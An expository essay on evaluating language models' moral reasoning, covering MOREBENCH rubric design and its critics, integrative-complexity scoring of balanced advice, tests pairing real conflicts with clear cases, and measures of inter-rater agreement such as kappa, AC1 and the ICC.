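*MOREBENCH* concludes that models are poor at making trade-offs between moral considerations, but its sample rubric gives a reason for caution. Each of the seven criteria labelled "logical process" requires a specific consequence or consideration, such as the loss of grant funding if the team turns back. The criterion about weighing competing values is labelled "identifying", and the one about justifying the conclusion is labelled "helpful outcome". If other rubrics use the labels this way, models lose some marks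 for omitting a particular consequence rather than for weighing badly. An evaluator who wants a separate score for weighing should choose criteria by their content rather than their label.

The high figure for harmless outcome also needs careful interpretation. In the Himalayan rubric, both criteria under this heading are penalties, so a blank response would lose no points on them.

Traces are also a poor guide to the advice a user receives. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 32.3 per cent of the helpful-outcome criteria in its traces but 67.4 per cent in its responses. The response that followed its trace about the COVID tests may well have included practical suggestions.

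A smaller set of 150 cases tests whether models can apply an ethical theory, not just name it. Each prompt defines one of five theories and tells the model to reason within it. Responses averaged 77.4 per cent for Kantian ethics and 76.0 for utilitarianism, but 68.8 for Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives moral rules from bargains that self-interested people would accept. Since the prompts define each theory, unfamiliar terms can't fully explain the gap. *MOREBENCH* suggests that Kantian ethics and utilitarianism may be more common in the academic literature, or that training may favour them.

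### Giving models the philosophers' task

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MOREBENCH* makes models look worse than they are. Anyone answering a dilemma has to choose what to discuss, so leaving a point out doesn't prove ignorance of it. The philosophers who wrote the rubrics didn't have to choose, because they were asked to list everything a good answer might contain. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write rubrics for 100 of the cases, following the main instructions the philosophers had received. A model judge then checked whether each point in the philosophers' rubric appeared in the model's. The table compares the results with the same models' scores for ordinary answers.

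| Model | Points captured by its list (%) | Score of its open answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The first three models can evidently identify many considerations that they leave out of their answers. Longer lists are only part of the explanation. In a similar sample of 100 cases, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per case and Claude Opus 4.6 about 28, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 23, the same as the philosophers.

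Still, covering many points is easier in a list, because the writer doesn't have to connect the items, decide between them or recommend anything, and every line can introduce another consideration. The check was also more lenient than the one for open answers, since the judge only had to find the same underlying point somewhere in the list, even if it was phrased as a fault to avoid. A stricter comparison, based on similar wording, matched only 53.5 per cent of the philosophers' points across 500 cases. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that this method misses points that two writers phrase differently, so the true coverage probably lies between the two figures.

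The results for small models show the limits of the list task most clearly. Llama 3.1 8B captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its open answers scored 18 points lower, so the lists don't measure what makes Gemini's answers better. Zhu and Lazar take the result as evidence that even small models have enough moral knowledge. But broad items such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" may also capture many specific points. Checking each rubric against a list written for a different dilemma would help test this. If those lists also captured most of the points, a high capture rate would be little evidence that a model had identified what matters in a particular case.

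Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only the models or only the philosophers raised. Across 11 models and 100 cases, there were 5,748 model-only points and 2,542 philosopher-only points, although Zhu and Lazar had chosen cases likely to favour the philosophers. But 2,559 of these model-only points concern practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. These are reasonable demands, but many would fit any dilemma. Without that category, the ratio of model-only to philosopher-only points falls from 2.3 to 1.6. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers raised slightly more unique points than the models, 917 to 878.

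The philosopher's and GPT-5.4's rubrics differed in kind on a case in which a music journalist has to decide whether to write an anniversary article about a band after allegations against its singer. The philosopher's rubric included two points missing from GPT-5.4's, that another journalist may write the article anyway and that the other band members may be blameless. GPT-5.4's had its own additions, that the journalist is a lifelong fan and may be biased, and a suggestion to consult an editor. Both pairs of points are useful, but the philosopher's bear more directly on what refusing would achieve and whom it would hurt.

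### What happens when the criteria are reworded

Part of the gap between lists and answers comes from how the philosophers worded their criteria. Zhu and Lazar collected 5,181 pairs in which a philosopher's criterion and a model's criterion made the same or nearly the same point, and scored the same response against both. Responses met the philosophers' version 81.4 per cent of the time and the models' version 89.4 per cent of the time.

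In a case about taking a German shepherd to college, the philosopher's criterion was that the response "honestly assesses" whether a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for a large, active dog. The model's criterion was that the response considers the dog's welfare and whether dormitory life would suit it. The same response failed the philosopher's criterion and passed the model's. Words such as "honestly" add a condition that is hard to judge and has little to do with the reasoning.

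Other extra conditions are useful. For a case about retracting a scientific paper, the philosopher's criterion required the response to give the possible legal consequences and explain "how they affect the reasoning". The model's version required only that the response acknowledge the legal risks. The response again failed the philosopher's version and passed the model's, but here the philosopher's wording tests the third of the four steps, while the model's tests hardly more than the first or second.

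Zhu and Lazar then revised the rubrics. Under *MOREBENCH*'s instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include, not just one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria in the public cases against this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposed changes. The revision changed 44 per cent of the criteria, and the mean score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

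Some criteria clearly needed revision. In a case about someone reluctant to take medication, the original criterion required an explanation that refusing would leave the therapist with "an unclear path forward", which a good response could easily omit. The new version requires the response to address the practical implications of declining medication, including the effect on treatment options and future care.

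But the revision probably made the affected criteria too easy. In a check on five models, responses satisfied between 52 and 59 per cent of these criteria before the change and 94 to 97 per cent afterwards. For the criteria that needed no revision, the figure was between 84 and 89 per cent both before and after. In the medication example, "explains" became "addresses", which a response can satisfy with less argument.

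The number of faulty criteria is also uncertain. When three model judges from different companies applied the generality rule to a sample, all three rejected 24 per cent of the philosophers' criteria but only 6 per cent of those written by models. The philosophers' rubrics did worst with every judge, but model judges may also favour wording like their own.

Easier criteria separate models less. With the new criteria, the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6, and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that small models can organise moral considerations well. But the scores would be the same if the new criteria were too easy to distinguish a good analysis from a superficial one.

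Zhu and Lazar point out that a score of 60 per cent means little without knowing what people would score on the same task. The strong answers from *MOREBENCH*'s validation, which trained philosophers wrote in 500 words, offer some support for this. They averaged 0.53 and 0.55. If those averages are on the same scale as the models' scores, the philosophers did worse than the average model response, which scored 72.3 per cent. Most of the models wrote more, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored 63.4 per cent with responses that averaged about 2,000 characters, well short of 500 words. So it would be a mistake to read 70 per cent on the original rubrics as a poor result, or as a measure of how far models fall short of experts.

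None of this shows that models weigh considerations well. Zhu and Lazar say the current rubric method can't test whether a recommendation is consistent with the reasoning. Splitting many of the criteria would be a better fix. The one about legal consequences could become two, one for identifying the risk of a lawsuit and another for explaining how that risk affects the decision. Each would be easy to judge, and the scores would show which step the response missed.

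### When nobody points out the relevant facts

In most test cases, the writer has already done some of the model's reasoning. Kilov and colleagues describe how the writer typically keeps only the details that matter, uses loaded verbs such as "steal" and ends with an explicit choice. The manager's dilemma has the same weakness. It mentions little besides the layoff and the house, so a response can hardly miss them. A harder version would be a long message about an office move. In it, the manager would mention that her friend wants to borrow her van once he has signed for his new house, and she would attach a list of people who will lose their jobs.

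Kilov and colleagues ran one experiment with 12 published cases and a second with 12 new ones. For the new cases, they removed morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant detail. People then compared answers from six models with answers from non-experts and, in the second experiment, professional philosophers. The figures below, calculated from the Bradley–Terry strengths, show how often each model's answer is expected to beat the non-expert's at identifying the morally relevant features.

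| Model | Published cases (%) | New cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 47 |

Both models were significantly better than the non-experts on the published cases and significantly worse on the new ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash matched the non-experts on the published cases but was also worse on the new ones. GPT-4o and o1 did better than the non-experts on the published cases but did not differ significantly from them on the new ones, and neither did Llama 3.3. The difficulty was specific to finding which features mattered and judging how much they mattered. No model was significantly worse than the non-experts in either experiment at giving reasons for the features and combining them into a conclusion.

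The comparison has several weaknesses. The second experiment used different cases, different human answers and mostly British raters, whereas most raters in the first lived in North America. Any of these differences could have contributed to the change. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also edited the new cases, which may have helped it. The human answers were the best of several, and Kilov and colleagues did not control for differences in style, which the raters could see. All six models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the method remains useful, because a response can't get credit for finding a fact if the prompt has already singled it out.

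The philosophers did no better than the non-experts on any of the five tasks. Perhaps these everyday cases didn't need special training, or perhaps the raters, who had none themselves, couldn't recognise what the philosophers did better.

### Perceived moral expertise

That second possibility matters for studies that ask ordinary readers who gives better moral advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and saw no significant difference in nuance.

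The study's abstract doesn't mention any control for length, and the ratings alone can't rule out an effect of length or style. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023) compared advice matched for length. It took 20 dilemmas from the same column and prompted GPT-4 to imitate the column's format. The median length was 323 words for GPT-4 and 322 for Appiah. Online participants, business students and experts judged how useful the advice was, and the result was a tie.

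The two studies do not show that length explains GPT-4o's advantage, because they used different models and asked different questions, and a slight preference is close to a tie. Settling the question would require showing raters the same GPT-4o advice at two lengths, with the same reasons in both.

Style raises the same doubt. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by people. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes that preference to style. The study compared only ten pairs of texts, and undergraduates wrote the human ones, so it provides little evidence of how GPT-4 compares with experts.

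Readers' ratings are good evidence of whether people will trust advice, but they are weaker evidence of reasoning than a rubric with separate criteria for facts and for weighing considerations. This is because a general question about thoughtfulness leaves each reader to decide what counts as thoughtful.

### From performance to competence

Even a good rubric only assesses what a model produced. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper that Josh May co-wrote, defines moral performance as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs. It defines moral competence as the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. All four sample criteria for the manager's case measure performance, including the one about weighing, because a model can write a relevant reason that had no influence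 on its advice.

The distinction matters most when a model will face cases that nobody has checked. Haas and colleagues recommend combining confirmatory and adversarial tests. In the manager's case, a confirmatory test could use the change described earlier, in which the friend can cancel the purchase at no cost. An adversarial test might add a sad story about the manager's journey to work, which should not change the model's judgment.

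Models sometimes fail tests of the second kind. According to Zhu and Lazar's summary, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* that incidental emotional context can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. However, Huang (2026) argues in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that one much-discussed inconsistency comes from the form of the question and not from shifts in moral judgement. An evaluator testing for moral distraction should therefore also vary the order and wording of the options, to measure how much these changes alone affect the verdict.

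In a different kind of test, *MOREBENCH* replaced models' own traces with arguments that experts had written for 30 cases. Models changed their original choice 1 to 10 per cent of the time when the inserted argument supported it, and 81 to 92 per cent of the time when the argument supported the other option. So the content of a trace can affect what a model decides, but the models may have followed the inserted argument's conclusion regardless of how good its reasons were. Inserting the weak arguments that the experts also wrote for these cases would help to check this, because a model that responds to the quality of the reasons should change its choice less often for a weak argument than for a strong one.

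## How can recognition of a real conflict be told from stock phrases of balance?

Response B uses phrases of balance without showing that anything conflicts, and models often write this way. *MOREBENCH*, for instance, describes some models as offering detached analysis and a "nuanced compromise". An evaluator who wants to credit responses for recognising a tension needs a criterion that such phrases can't meet by themselves.

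Psychologists faced a similar problem when they studied speeches, letters and essays. Their most developed measure is integrative complexity, a scale from 1 to 7 for how far a text distinguishes perspectives and connects them.

### Differentiation and integration

Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, divide the scale into differentiation and integration. Differentiation means recognising different dimensions of a subject, or different perspectives on it. Integration means connecting those perspectives, for example by describing a trade-off or by bringing them under a broader concept. A writer can't connect perspectives without first distinguishing them, so a text has to show differentiation before it can score for integration. The coder scores the structure of the reasoning, regardless of which side it favours.

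The table follows the definitions in *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (1992), with invented examples for the manager's case.

| Score | Structure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One perspective | "You gave your word, so say nothing." |
| 3 | At least two perspectives, with no connection | "You owe the company your silence, but your friend also has a claim to know." |
| 5 | An explicit connection between perspectives | "If you keep the promise he may sign for a house he can't pay for, and if you warn him you break it, so you can't fully honour both." |
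| 7 | A general principle that explains how the perspectives interact | "A promise of confidence binds you as far as breaking it would hurt those who rely on it, so it gives way to a friend about to buy a house but not to a colleague who is merely curious." |

Coders give a 2, 4 or 6 when a passage implies the next level without stating it.

Response A probably earns a 5, because it treats both the promise and the friend's interests as legitimate and compares what each side would lose. A strict coder might give it a 4, because it never states outright that the manager can't fully honour both. In response B, the paragraph under "Weighing both sides" is a 3, because it presents two obligations without connecting them. The last paragraph doesn't describe a reconciliation, though a coder might be tempted to give it a 4 because a choice that "honours your values while respecting everyone involved"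 sounds like one.

Suedfeld and colleagues report that in most studies using an early version of the test, in which people wrote for one to three minutes on a set topic, the majority of scores fell between 1 and 2. Response B's score of 3 would beat most of those. The boundary between 3 and 4, where integration begins, is therefore the one that matters for an evaluator.

Coders usually score each paragraph and average the results. That suits a politician's speeches, but it can give good advice a low score. If one paragraph of a response earns a 5 and three paragraphs of sympathy and practical detail earn a 1 each, the average is 2. An evaluator of advice would do better to score the whole response as one passage.

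### Training coders, and the effect of length

According to Suedfeld and colleagues, coders usually qualify to use the scale at the end of a workshop lasting up to two weeks, by agreeing with an expert on 85 per cent of passages or by producing scores that correlate with the expert's at 0.85. The correlation standard is looser in one respect, because a trainee who always scored one point too high would still have a perfect correlation. People can also train themselves with materials from the University of British Columbia, whose *Welcome to the Complexity Materials Download Page* advises patience because the practice passages are deliberately difficult.

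Even qualified coders sometimes differ. *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (Robertson, Aiello and Quercia, 2019) mentions that the official handbook allows two scorers to be as much as two points apart on a passage. Responses A and B are about that far apart, so an evaluator needs more than one coder to be confident of the gap.

Longer texts tend to score higher. Suedfeld and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Coren and Suedfeld in which complexity correlated with word count, sentence length and the use of words of more than three syllables. But these features accounted for only a small part of the variance in scores.

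General ratings of quality can depend on length much more. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the explanations people wrote for their forecasts of world events. Human ratings of these explanations correlated at 0.62 with the square root of their word count, so length accounted for 38 per cent of the variance. Yet length had almost no relation to the accuracy of individual forecasts. The two studies used different texts and raters, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that ratings depend less on length when raters are asked about a specific structure than when they are asked about quality in general. The passages in complexity research are short, averaging about 70 words on the official coding test, so coders of model responses may still need checking with padded copies.

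### What happens when a program counts the phrases

Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, explain that coders treat "on the other hand" as a sign of a possible score of 3 and "absolutely" as a sign of a possible score of 1. Coders must still read the passage, because such phrases are neither necessary nor sufficient for any score.

AutoIC, a program that Conway and colleagues introduced in 2014, scores a passage by searching for more than 3,500 words and phrases that experts associated with complex or simple writing. A passage starts with a score of 1, and "on the other hand" adds two points. More phrases of differentiation like this one can't raise the score above 3, because higher scores require phrases of integration, such as "proportional to" and "integrated with".

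These rules copy the order of the human scale, but a writer can satisfy them without any reasoning. Suppose response B ended with "Let your honesty be proportional to your care and integrated with your values." A human coder would find no connection in that sentence between the promise and the house, but AutoIC would find two integration phrases. This can happen whenever a language model writes in a style full of such phrases, even without any attempt to defeat the program.

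In the original tests, AutoIC's scores correlated with those of human experts at an average of 0.46 for single paragraphs and 0.82 for whole documents. The analytic thinking score from LIWC, a general program that counts words in categories such as emotion and causation, correlated with expert complexity scores at only 0.14.

The document figure is higher because errors partly cancel out. In one paragraph "on the other hand" may introduce a trivial remark, and in another the writer may describe a conflict without using any listed phrase. Suppose that every paragraph in a document has the same true complexity, and that AutoIC's errors in different paragraphs are independent. If a single paragraph's score correlates with the true level at *r*, the average of *n* paragraphs correlates with it at:

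*r*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*²)

With *r* at 0.46, averaging eight paragraphs would raise the correlation to about 0.83.

But averaging can't remove an error that recurs in every paragraph. If a model habitually writes "on the other hand" without introducing a second perspective, AutoIC will overrate all of its paragraphs, and more text will only make the wrong score more consistent. Many responses are also too short for averaging to help much. Response A is a single paragraph, so the correlation of 0.46 better indicates how AutoIC would perform on it.

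Other word-counting methods can score the same word in opposite ways. Dobbrick, Jakob and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Theory-Informed Dictionary Approaches with "Glass-box" Machine Learning*, tested a formula that adds and subtracts ten LIWC categories. It subtracts points for words such as "but", on the theory that writers use them to exclude other views. Robertson and colleagues, working from the official handbook, list "but" as a sign of differentiation. In response A, the formula would subtract points for the "but" in "But if he buys now", which introduces the conflict. Dobbrick and colleagues found that the formula's biggest weakness was its fixed, equal weights, and that learning the weights from human scores improved it most.

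The methods also fail on the passages that matter most for evaluating tension. On the official 30-passage test, Robertson and colleagues' best program, which considers grammar as well as vocabulary, scored 16 passages correctly and AutoIC scored 13. Neither correctly scored any of the five passages whose correct score was above 4. Robertson and colleagues rounded AutoIC's fractional scores down, which may have made some of its answers wrong. Still, the test gives no evidence that either program can recognise an explicit connection between perspectives.

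### Can language models do better?

A language model can take account of meaning, so it should be harder to mislead with single phrases. Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o score 55,463 explanations of forecasts as 0, 1 or 2 on each of 60 patterns of reasoning, including "Dialectical Reasoning", confirmation bias and attention to past data. A combination of these scores correlated with forecasters' accuracy over a season at 0.51, compared with 0.39 for a combination of older measures that included AutoIC's. For individual forecasts, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.06.

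This is good evidence that the model extracted more useful information from the text. But the target was accuracy, and the score combined many patterns, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o can recognise a conflict of values. A more directly useful finding is that when GPT-4o scored each pattern in a separate request, only 60 per cent of its scores matched those from scoring all the patterns together. Karvetski and colleagues suggest that seeing related patterns side by side helps the model distinguish them. An evaluator can define hedging, listing and weighing in the same prompt, then check the model's labels against a person's.

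Madl and Cook-Greuter (2026), in *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions*, came closer to the complexity scale. They had a language model write small programs that measure features such as sentence structure and connecting words, then combined the results to predict the complexity scores that human raters gave. Agreement coefficients were 0.73 and 0.77 on two collections of texts. But these programs still measure the form of the language, and nobody tested them on prose that imitates balance.

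Madl and Cook-Greuter also gave GPT-4o and o3 the full scoring manual for a related scale, which rates the maturity of a person's outlook. The models matched the expert's rating only 40 to 45 per cent of the time, while a specially trained system reached 86 per cent. Both general models are now old and were prompted to give only the rating, so a current model with a better prompt might do well. But an evaluator can't assume that having the manual will make a model score complexity accurately. UBC's practice passages aren't a safe test of a model's scoring, since they have been online with their correct scores for over twenty years and may be in its training data. Fresh passages scored by trained coders would be better.

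### Hedging, listing and stating the loss

Three kinds of sentence can make advice sound balanced:

- **Hedging** weakens the writer's commitment: "It may be wise to think carefully before saying anything."
- **Listing** mentions something on each side: "Confidentiality matters, and so does friendship."
- **Stating the loss** tells the reader what each choice gives up: "If you stay silent, he may take on a mortgage he can't pay. If you warn him, you break a promise the company relies on."

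Only the last sentence describes a tension. Hedging may simply show that the writer lacks information, and two things can both matter without conflicting.

A response may score highly for covering both sides just by listing the values on each. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), models gave advice on medical cases in which some of four clinical values favoured one option and some the other. The study measured how fully each response mentioned the values on both sides, excluding sentences that only restated the facts. The average score was 0.86 out of 1, although the models' recommendations remained highly consistent. That consistency is not a fault if the advice is right. However, the measure credits a mention whether or not the response explains how following one value would compromise the other.

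Hedged reasoning can also end in an unhedged answer. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) includes part of a reasoning trace by Qwen3-32B about a bank account. The trace includes both losses: debiting the account violates a customer's consent, and someone loses her job if it isn't debited. The trace goes on to "maybe the answer is no" and "maybe they see it as a necessary evil", but the final answer is a plain "No". The correct answer was that the case was ambiguous. A rater who rewarded the hedges would have missed that they had no effect on the answer.

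The complexity scale doesn't fully solve this problem, because a trade-off is only one of the connections that earn a 5. In one of Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock's sample passages for a 5, the speaker argues that acting on global warming would bring both jobs and a cleaner environment, connecting the two goals by denying that they conflict. In the manager's case, a response could make a real connection, that promises and friendships both depend on trust, without mentioning what she has to give up.

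An evaluator can also test whether a response recognizes a real conflict by using only that response to complete two sentences: "If she tells him, the downside is..." and "If she doesn't, the downside is..." From response A, the evaluator can write that telling him breaks a promise the company relies on, and that silence may leave him with a mortgage and no income. From response B, the evaluator can write only that she would fall short on friendship or on discretion. A response can pass this test without phrases like "however" or "on the other hand".

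### When the simple answer is right

The main objection to scoring complexity is that a more complex answer isn't always better. Suppose a colleague whose own job is safe asks the manager, out of curiosity, who will be laid off. "Don't tell him, because you promised and he has no need to know" scores 1. "Confidentiality matters, but openness between colleagues is important too" scores 3, although it is worse advice. It presents a clear case as if the considerations on each side were comparable, a fault called false balance.

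Suedfeld and colleagues, the psychologists who developed the scale, accept this point. In their 2003 chapter, they call complexity "normatively neutral" and give examples of simple positions that most people now admire. In the 1850s, American abolitionists demanded an end to slavery whatever the consequences, while moderates with more complex views also tried to preserve the Union. In the 1930s, Churchill argued that Nazi Germany understood only force, while Chamberlain balanced deterrence with reassurance.

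Writers may also add complexity to impress an audience. Suedfeld and colleagues describe experiments in which students' writing was more complex when they expected to discuss their views with someone whose opinions they didn't know. Being accountable also made people more likely to procrastinate, leave the decision to others and attend to irrelevant information. Response B shares some of these faults, since it decides nothing and sends the manager to "trusted sources".

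Yet complexity is appropriate when values conflict. In another experiment that Suedfeld and colleagues describe, students wrote more complex essays about two values they had rated as highly conflicting, such as protecting the environment and growing the economy, than about two that hardly conflicted. A good adviser's answers should vary in the same way. A score for one response can't show whether a model's answers do, because a model that treats every question as a dilemma will also look perceptive on a real one.

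### Pairing a real conflict with a clear case

Lee and colleagues' test shows how to measure the difference. They collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas and described several characters who might face each one. Some characters cared equally about the values on both sides. Others recognised both values but gave one priority. Each model had to judge whether the character would find a particular action acceptable and answer "Yes", "No" or "Ambiguous". "Ambiguous" was correct for the first kind of character and wrong for the second. The table shows the accuracy of four of the 14 models tested.

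| Model | Values equally important (%) | One value has priority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | 62.9 | 85.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.0 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24.1 | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 12.5 | 97.0 |

The order of these four models in one column is the reverse of their order in the other. An evaluator who used only clear cases would put DeepSeek first, although it did worse than random guessing when the values were equally important. One who used only balanced cases would reward a model that answered "Ambiguous" every time. Subtracting one rate from the other avoids both mistakes:

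discrimination = share of real conflicts called conflicts − share of clear cases called conflicts

A model scores 0 if it finds a conflict in every case or in none. GPT-5 scores between 0.19 and 0.24, and Mistral between 0.48 and 0.63. The scores are ranges because a wrong answer in a clear case could be either "Ambiguous" or the wrong choice between "Yes" and "No". These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method will stay useful longer than the ranking.

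Advice needs a different standard, because the manager has to do something even if the considerations are close. A response should state the loss on each side and still recommend an action, not just call her case ambiguous. Lee and colleagues also asked whether a character who gave one value priority would feel uncomfortable about the decision, and GPT-5 correctly answered yes 98.6 per cent of the time. So even a model that rarely chose "Ambiguous" could identify, when asked, that a firm decision may involve a loss. Advice should be judged on whether it mentions that loss without a prompt.

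An evaluator can pair the manager's dilemma with either of two clear cases, each with one side of the conflict removed.

| Version | What a good response does |
|---|---|
| Original: she promised silence, and her friend is about to buy a house | States what each choice would cost, then recommends an action |
| HR has given her permission to tell him | Advises her to tell him now |
| A colleague whose job is safe asks, out of curiosity, who is on the list | Advises her to keep the promise |

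A model earns credit for its response to the original case only if it also handles the paired case correctly. Testing the model on both clear cases prevents it from passing by always favouring disclosure or always favouring silence. Response B would fail with either pair, because it states no specific loss in the original case and would be false balance in the clear ones. A response to a clear case may still mention the other side, as in "You did promise, but HR has released you", which is good reasoning because it explains why the promise no longer counts against telling him.

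The versions should be similar in length and tone, so that a model can't identify the clear case from its style. People who don't know the intended answers should also classify each version beforehand. In Lee and colleagues' study, three students did this and agreed almost perfectly, but they had to work out what a described character would think. People asked what the manager should do will disagree more often. If several of them see a real conflict in a supposedly clear version, the evaluator should rewrite it or leave it out, since a response that sees the same conflict may be right.

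## What does agreement between raters show?

Evaluators often report how well their raters agreed, as Lee and colleagues did for the three students who classified the dilemmas in their study. High agreement shows that the raters applied much the same standard, but not that it was the right one. The same ratings can also look reliable or unreliable depending on how the evaluator measures agreement.

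### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of responses to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that happens by chance. Two people who answer yes or no by tossing a coin will agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of responses on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance if the raters labeled the responses independently but kept their own proportions of yes and no. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for anything less.

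Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between raters, and D_e is the average expected by chance. The evaluator decides how much each disagreement counts. With yes-or-no labels, all disagreements count the same. With scores from 1 to 5, the usual choice is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5.

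The intraclass correlation, or ICC, estimates how much of the variation in numerical scores comes from differences between the responses rather than from error. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) distinguishes ten forms. They differ in whether they apply to a single rater's scores or to the average of several raters' scores, and in whether they measure absolute agreement or only consistency, which ignores a constant difference between raters.

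Suppose one rater gives four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter rater gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The consistency ICC for a single rater is 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) point out in *Intraclass correlation* that a higher consistency ICC is a sign of systematic differences between raters. If both raters score every response, the difference in strictness doesn't affect the ranking. But if the strict rater scores one model's responses and the lenient rater scores another's, the difference could decide which model wins.

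| Measure | Data it suits |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any labels, as a supplement to another measure |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters using categories, such as yes and no |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more raters using categories, ranks or numbers, even with some ratings missing |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more raters giving numerical scores |

### Why 90 per cent agreement can mean a kappa of 0.44

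Suppose two raters decide whether each of 40 responses weighs the considerations against each other, and they agree on 36. The table shows two ways this could happen. It also includes Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa.

| | Mostly yes | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 34 | 18 |
| Both say no | 2 | 18 |
| Only the first rater says yes | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second rater says yes | 2 | 2 |
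| Percentage agreement | 90 | 90 |
| Percentage expected by chance | 82 | 50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

In the first case, each rater says yes to 90 per cent of the responses. If their answers were independent, they would both say yes 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say no 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. In the second case, each rater says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is 0.80. Kappa falls as one label becomes more common, even though the raters agree just as often.

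Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call it a paradox that biases kappa, and favour AC1. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, reply that any reasonable measure has to depend on how common each label is. The 40 responses support their view. In the first case, each rater rejected four responses, but only two of those were the same. That is poor agreement if the evaluator wants to find the responses that fail to weigh anything.

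AC1 has the same form as kappa, but replaces p_e with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes labels. It is based on the assumptions that raters guess only on some responses and that an even split of labels is a sign of more guessing. In the first case, 2π(1 − π) is 0.18, so AC1 is 0.88.

Real ratings show a similar gap. Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, measured how well four pairs of raters agreed on diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. The pairs agreed on 88 to 100 per cent of cases, while kappa ranged from 0.57 to 1 and AC1 from 0.76 to 1. The researchers, who include Gwet, prefer AC1 because it stays closer to the percentage agreement.

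Vach and Gerke object that 2π(1 − π) is the chance that two independent raters disagree, so AC1 rises when one label dominates, even though raters are then more likely to agree by luck. Suppose the two raters again reject four responses each, but never the same ones. They still agree on 80 per cent of the responses. Kappa is −0.11, the lowest possible value for raters who each reject four, but AC1 is 0.76. An evaluator who reported only AC1 would present these raters as reliable.

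It is safer to report the four counts along with kappa, and to calculate agreement separately for each label. In the first case, when one rater says yes, the other agrees 94 per cent of the time, but when one says no, the other agrees only 50 per cent of the time. Readers can understand those two figures without a verbal scale. On the most common scale, by Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, but they acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

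The ICC also depends on the responses being rated. Koo and Li warn that it can be low because the items hardly differ, even if the raters are careful. Suppose the raters' errors have a variance of 0.5. If the responses' true scores have a variance of 1, reliability is 1/1.5, or 0.67. If an evaluator tests only strong models and the variance of the true scores drops to 0.25, reliability falls to 0.33, although the raters are just as accurate.

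### Narrow criteria and broad qualities

Raters tend to agree more when they have less to interpret. For *MOREBENCH*, two experts independently decided whether responses from three models met each criterion in 100 cases, and their kappa was 0.75. Each criterion covers a single point, such as whether the response considers the loss of grant funding.

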